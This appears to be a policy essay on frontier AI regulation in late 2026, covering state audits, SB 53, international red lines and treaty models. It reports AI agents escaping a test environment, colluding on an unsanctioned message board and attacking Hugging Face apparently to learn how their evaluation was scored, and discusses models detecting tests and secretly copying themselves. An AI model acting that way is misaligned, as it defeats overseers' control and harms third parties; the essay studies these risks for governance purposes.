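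Whether the Illinois audits work will depend on what people expect them to establish. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the auditor evaluates whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, assesses its internal controls and identifies any material deviations. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to put 200 dangerous requests to each new model and to add filters if more than two of the answers are useful. An auditor can read the logs, confirm that the developer ran the test before release and check the reported score. This is similar to what auditors do in other industries and needs no breakthrough in AI research. But the auditor can't tell from the logs whether those 200 requests are a good measure of danger.

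Such an audit would still be useful, because outsiders otherwise have to take a company's word that it followed its framework. But it could also give developers a reason to make their frameworks vaguer, unless auditors or the attorney general treated vagueness as a fault. An auditor has more chances to find a breach of a precise promise than of a promise to make "strong arguments" that the risk is low.

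The EU's experience with its high-risk standards shows that setting a deadline does not guarantee a method will be ready in time. Illinois has set an easier task, since the audits cover only a few companies and can start from each company's own framework. The law also avoids the main weakness of New York City's bias audits because it uses computation and revenue to determine who needs an audit, rather than relying on a company's own account of how it uses its software.

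There is still no settled method for judging the tests themselves. Illinois requires auditors to have appropriate expertise and to follow generally accepted auditing standards. Such standards cover how to gather evidence and stay independent, but not how to tell a thorough red-teaming exercise from a weak one. A separate California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out audits under state law, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A register would help developers find auditors and help the state track them, but it would not provide a method for judging tests.

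In 2028, a few firms will probably give Illinois competent audits of whether the companies paying them kept their promises. The audits could lead to better methods if the auditors publish how they worked, so that others can compare their approaches. Otherwise, the state could have years of audits without learning which tests are worth running.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has made publishing frameworks and reports on new models a legal duty rather than a voluntary practice. Beginning on 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly summaries of the incident reports it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. In early December 2026 the public had no official count of either kind of report. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the summaries will contain only anonymous, aggregated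 information. Because there are so few large developers, preserving anonymity may require officials to leave out the details most useful to researchers.

California's main legal action over frontier AI that year was its November suit against OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping its test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigations.

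The complaint's caption cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. An unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute, so the state's claim may still rely on SB 53. That law forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The older laws also let the state ask a court to order changes at the company, whereas the penalty for breaking SB 53's safety and reporting rules is a fine.

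It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack. As far as is known, the attack did not kill or injure anyone or cause anything close to $1 billion in damage. The remaining ground for requiring a report is the clause on deceptive models, but OpenAI could argue that its agents did not deceive it, or that the episode did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. There is no agreed way to measure such an increase, so what developers must report depends partly on an open technical question.

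The most informative public account of the agents' behaviour came from METR, an outside evaluator. Its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. METR presumably needed OpenAI to give it access to the agents' reasoning, and SB 53 gives outside evaluators no right to such access.

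## The call for international red lines

The laws in California, New York and Illinois leave each developer to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to release. In September 2025 a campaign asked the world's governments to make some of those decisions together by agreeing on red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that they would forbid regardless of the benefits.

### What the campaign asked for

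Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the yearly session of the UN General Assembly. More than 200 people and 50 organisations had signed by the launch, and those numbers later passed 300 and 90. The signatories include 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, 11 former heads of state and ministers, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic's head of information security. Senator Wiener also signed, as did Gillian Hadfield, whose proposal for regulatory markets would leave methods to private firms. The best-known political leaders on the list had left office, so the call showed wide support among experts but not among the governments it addressed.

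The text urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". In its own, more modest plan, the campaign hoped that by then the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them. Fifteen months would have been very little time to finish a treaty.

The campaign gave examples of red lines but endorsed no fixed list, leaving the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. Some examples prohibit uses of AI, such as mass surveillance or letting it decide on a nuclear launch, while others prohibit behavior by the system itself, such as copying itself without permission. Leaving the list open made the call easier to sign, because somebody who cared only about biological weapons did not have to take a position on surveillance. However, a signature does not show which prohibitions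 the signatory would accept.

### Agreeing on what to forbid

The call describes red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". A government that wants AI mainly for economic growth is unlikely to agree on what AI is for with one that wants it for its army or for watching its own citizens. But none of them gains from an engineered pandemic or from a model that nobody can switch off, so they could forbid both. This Goals-first argument requires much less agreement than a shared vision of AI would.

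There is some evidence that people in different countries can agree on limits for AI. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The red lines campaign also held six workshops in five countries and reports that the same six concerns came up each time, including biological and similar weapons, loss of control, and children's safety. The workshops are weaker evidence, since people who attend a workshop on red lines probably share many concerns already.

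Autonomous weapons were among the six, and several military powers still refuse to negotiate a ban on them. In 2021, the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but it has no legal force, and each government can decide that its own surveillance is not "mass" surveillance. The argument therefore works best for harms that no government wants to be able to cause, and less well when a prohibition would take away something a powerful state has or wants.

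### Two lines made precise

The campaign wants red lines to be "clear and verifiable". An essay on the OECD's AI policy website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, suggests how to define one. Policymakers would first describe conduct that is plainly acceptable and conduct that is plainly not, then narrow the grey area between them by considering cases.

A ban on AI that poses as a human being would plainly cover a chatbot that tells a lonely customer it is a woman living nearby, but not one that plays a detective in a game, because the player knows what it is. A customer service program that calls itself Anna and never mentions being software is a borderline case. Negotiators could settle it by requiring the program to disclose what it is at the start and whenever somebody sincerely asks. They would also have to decide whether the ban covers imitating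 a particular person's voice, which is a different kind of deception.

Inspectors can test a public chatbot by posing as customers. If they ask it 1,000 times whether it is human and get no false answers, the true rate of false answers could still plausibly be 0.3 per cent, or 300 a day for a service that receives the question 100,000 times a day. A literal prohibition allows none, so the treaty would need either to set a tolerated rate or to require that the system be built in a certain way. If the service breaks the rule, a regulator can fine the company or suspend the service, much as it would for false advertising. Fraudsters who run their own models in private are harder to find, but the police have the same difficulty with other kinds of fraud.

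A ban on self-replication looks easier to define because copying is a specific act. The OECD.AI essay contrasts it with "power-seeking", which is hard to tell apart from a system's ordinary efforts to get the computing power it needs for a task. Negotiators might forbid a model from starting a working copy of itself on any computer unless a responsible person has approved the copy there. An agent that starts 50 helpers within a limit set by an engineer would comply, but one that secretly moves its parameters to a rented server would break the rule. The case is less clear if an engineer tells an agent to keep a service running whatever happens, and the agent starts a copy on a rented server when a data centre fails. The rule could cover this case by requiring each approval to specify the place and the number of copies.

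The campaign's example goes much further and would forbid developing systems "capable of" replicating or significantly improving themselves without authorisation. An agent that can install complicated software on a rented server may well be able to install itself if it can access its own parameters, so a ban on the capability could cover many useful models. A ban on the act alone would allow punishment only after the copy existed. The restriction on "significantly improving" is even harder to apply. If engineers use a model to write most of the code for training its successor and approve the changes in bulk, it is unclear whether a person has meaningfully authorised the improvement.

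To test for self-replication, evaluators could give a model access to its own parameters, some money and a few servers to rent, all inside a sealed network. They could test its ability by asking it to copy itself. To see whether it would do so without being asked, they could give it an ordinary task and tell it that a newer model will replace it tomorrow. As in other evaluations, a model that makes no attempt may have recognised the test.

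Inspectors would need much more access than they need for a chatbot. They would have to run the model with its safeguards off, read its logs and confirm that the company uses the same model they tested. The campaign suggests an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that no nuclear material has gone missing. A similar check would not detect the copying of a model's parameters, because the original stays in place.

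| What the line needs | AI that poses as a person | AI that copies itself |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Negotiators can settle it through cases | The same for copying, but there is no agreed measure of "significant" self-improvement |
| Test | Sampling gives a rate of lying, but no method can show that the rate is zero | No reliable test of what a model would do when it does not suspect a test |
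| Access for inspectors | A customer's access is enough for public services | Parameters, logs and computers, with no established way to confirm which model a company is running |
| Response to a breach | Fines or suspension | Shutting down the original, but no proven way to find copies on unknown computers |

The definitions mostly have to be negotiated, while most of the open research problems concern testing and inspection. For self-replication, how to respond to a violation is also an open problem. Because a fine would not recover the copies, governments would have to act on near misses, such as a model that gains access to its own parameters but fails to move them.

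### Proof before the method exists

The OECD.AI essay proposes that developers show with high confidence, before release, that a system will not cross a red line. It says that the developers of many current language models "probably" cannot do this, because the models' inner workings are too opaque and the models learn by imitating people, who deceive one another and try to preserve themselves. The essay would set the requirement anyway, basing it on what people need protection from rather than on what developers can manage. It notes that nuclear regulators demand an extremely low probability of failure whether or not an operator knows how to build a plant that safe.

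The comparison with nuclear power is a good reply to a company that calls a safety requirement unfair because it cannot meet it. It is less helpful on how anyone would prove compliance. Nuclear engineers can estimate a plant's risk partly from the failure rates of its pumps and valves, but a language model has no comparable parts. Governments that enforced the requirement strictly might have to withdraw most of today's frontier models. The red line would then not be a lowest common denominator, because the United States and China would have to give up some of their most valuable technology.

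A narrower duty could avoid some of this burden. A developer could show that the model has no way to reach its parameters or to spend money without approval, rather than prove what the model would do. Security engineers know how to check such barriers, though agents have sometimes found ways around them. Martin and Kelly (2026) similarly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited.

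### Framework treaties

Countries that agree on an aim but not on the details can sign a framework treaty, which states the aim, sets up regular meetings and scientific reviews, and leaves measurable duties to later agreements, usually called protocols. The OECD.AI essay suggests this form for red lines. Two environmental treaties that took this form had very different results.

In the Vienna Convention of 1985, states promised to protect the ozone layer but not to cut any particular chemical. The Montreal Protocol set required cuts in 1987. It covered eight chemicals, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans, and weighted each by how much it damages ozone. A country that used 1,000 tonnes of a CFC with a weight of 1 and 500 tonnes of another with a weight of 0.6 had a total of 1,300 weighted tonnes. Industrial countries had to halve their CFC totals by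 the end of the 1990s and could choose which CFCs to cut.

When negotiators finished the protocol, scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The clearest evidence came from research flights whose results appeared only afterwards. The parties tightened the limits in 1990 and 1992, requiring industrial countries to stop nearly all CFC production by 1996. They could do this quickly because the protocol allows them to strengthen limits on chemicals it already covers, by a vote if necessary, without ratifying a new treaty. Countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals the protocol controlled.

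The 1992 climate convention also began with the aim of preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate. Its first protocol, agreed at Kyoto in 1997, required industrial countries to cut their emissions by about 5 per cent on average from 1990 levels. The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and developing countries had no targets. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target. By 2024, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60 per cent above their 1990 level.

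The ozone and climate treaties both put the goal before the numbers, so the order cannot explain the difference between them. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell substitutes, whereas fossil fuels powered almost the whole economy and were expensive to replace. The ozone parties restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. The climate parties have never agreed on a rule for voting on substantive decisions, so they generally need consensus.

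Few companies build frontier models, as in the ozone case, but much of the economy is coming to depend on them, as in the climate case. The comparison is more useful when made for one red line at a time. Few customers want an agent that copies itself without permission, and an agent that asks first is an easy substitute. An army that expects autonomous weapons to win battles has none. Even for self-replication, though, negotiators would have no equivalent of the weighted tonne. They could count incidents or measure computation, but neither would show how likely a model is to escape.

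The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a framework treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty commits its parties to keeping AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it has no measurable limits like those of the Montreal Protocol.

### The UN's parallel track

While the campaign sought prohibitions, the UN was building institutions to discuss AI in general. In 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to every country. The panel must present its findings at each Dialogue.

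Secretary-General António Guterres sometimes described this as putting science first. In February 2026, according to The Statesman's *UN chief Guterres calls for Science-led global AI governance*, he argued that governments could move beyond rough measures once "we understand what systems can do and what they cannot". At the opening of the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July, according to *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he said that the panel would provide the evidence and the Dialogue must provide direction. But in the same speech he demanded a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and asked companies not to let AI generate sexual images of children, and neither depended on the panel's report. He seems to have wanted governance to start with science when measuring risks, but with goals when addressing things he considered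 wrong in themselves.

Red lines were one of his four priorities, but they differed somewhat from the campaign's. He spoke of human rights and of keeping people in charge of decisions in courts, health care and policing, but did not mention self-replication as a red line.

The panel did not ask governments to wait for it. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio said science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, and fellow co-chair Maria Ressa said the consequences of waiting were getting worse (Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026)).

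In practice, the scientists and diplomats working on AI have little contact. Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, and Rebecca Finlay of the non-profit Partnership on AI helped lead the Dialogue's work on safety. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they complain that the two groups have "no structured way to talk to one another" and want a formal channel before the next Dialogue. The Montreal Protocol has one, since its parties must review their limits at least every four years on the basis of expert assessments. The UN panel has no comparable limits to inform, so it can describe the risks of AI without anybody having to decide how to respond.

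Many governments also had other priorities. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that the Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Capacity-building means giving poorer countries the skills, computers and institutions to use AI and cope with its risks. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), rich countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. A government without such a team may reasonably care more about getting one than about a treaty on self-replicating models.

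The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. It excluded military uses and was not meant to produce a negotiated outcome. At its close Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and basic transparency. His technology envoy had said beforehand that countries could use it to build their own safety systems, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation. States would therefore develop goals and methods at the same time, and neither would be binding.

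Asked about a "kill switch", Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should be able to cut off access to a frontier model in an emergency and said this should be a condition of sale, allAfrica (2026) reports. A small country could make that demand without an agreed definition of a red line, though it would need enough buying power for a developer to accept. The switch would protect the country from a service it had bought, but not from a model attacking it from abroad.

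### Where the call stands in December 2026

With less than four weeks left, governments had not agreed on the red lines the campaign asked for.

| What the campaign proposed | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| States endorse the first red lines at the Delhi summit in February | 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with no concrete commitments to regulate AI |
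| The UN panel publishes a brief on verifiable red lines | The panel began publishing briefs, but the one it released just before Bridgetown was about capacity-building |
| The July Dialogue sets out red lines in an outcome document | The co-chairs' summary recorded differing views on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of governance |
| The General Assembly invites negotiations, or willing states launch them | Apparently neither, although 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call to control frontier models |

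The call in the last row, led by Norway and Finland, is the most encouraging for the campaign. It began in September with 21 countries and the Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it seeks mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. Such a body could later check red lines, but the signatories have not committed to negotiating any. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) reports that China wants to build an alternative structure for governing AI, and a rival forum may divide the effort.

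Sceptics of the campaign can argue that vague red lines are unenforceable and may be worse than none, because governments get credit for signing them and then interpret them as they like. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports similar criticism that the Delhi declaration is too generic to protect the public. The campaign replies that negotiations produce precision, so nobody should demand it before they start.

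Two treaties that the campaign cites as successes provide evidence for both sides. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme after joining. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has lists of chemicals, amounts that trigger inspections, and a permanent inspectorate, which has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. Its negotiators worked out these details during the talks, but the talks took more than a decade.

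Chemists already knew how to identify nerve gas when those talks began. Negotiators on AI could agree on what counts as posing as a person or as approving a copy, but negotiation cannot produce a test that shows what a model will do when it detects no monitoring. Negotiators could still agree to fund research on such a test and, in the meantime, forbid the conduct it is meant to detect.

The next Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the Dialogue's co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also seek "common understandings" on priorities before a UN review that September. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade states to finish the framework he asked for.
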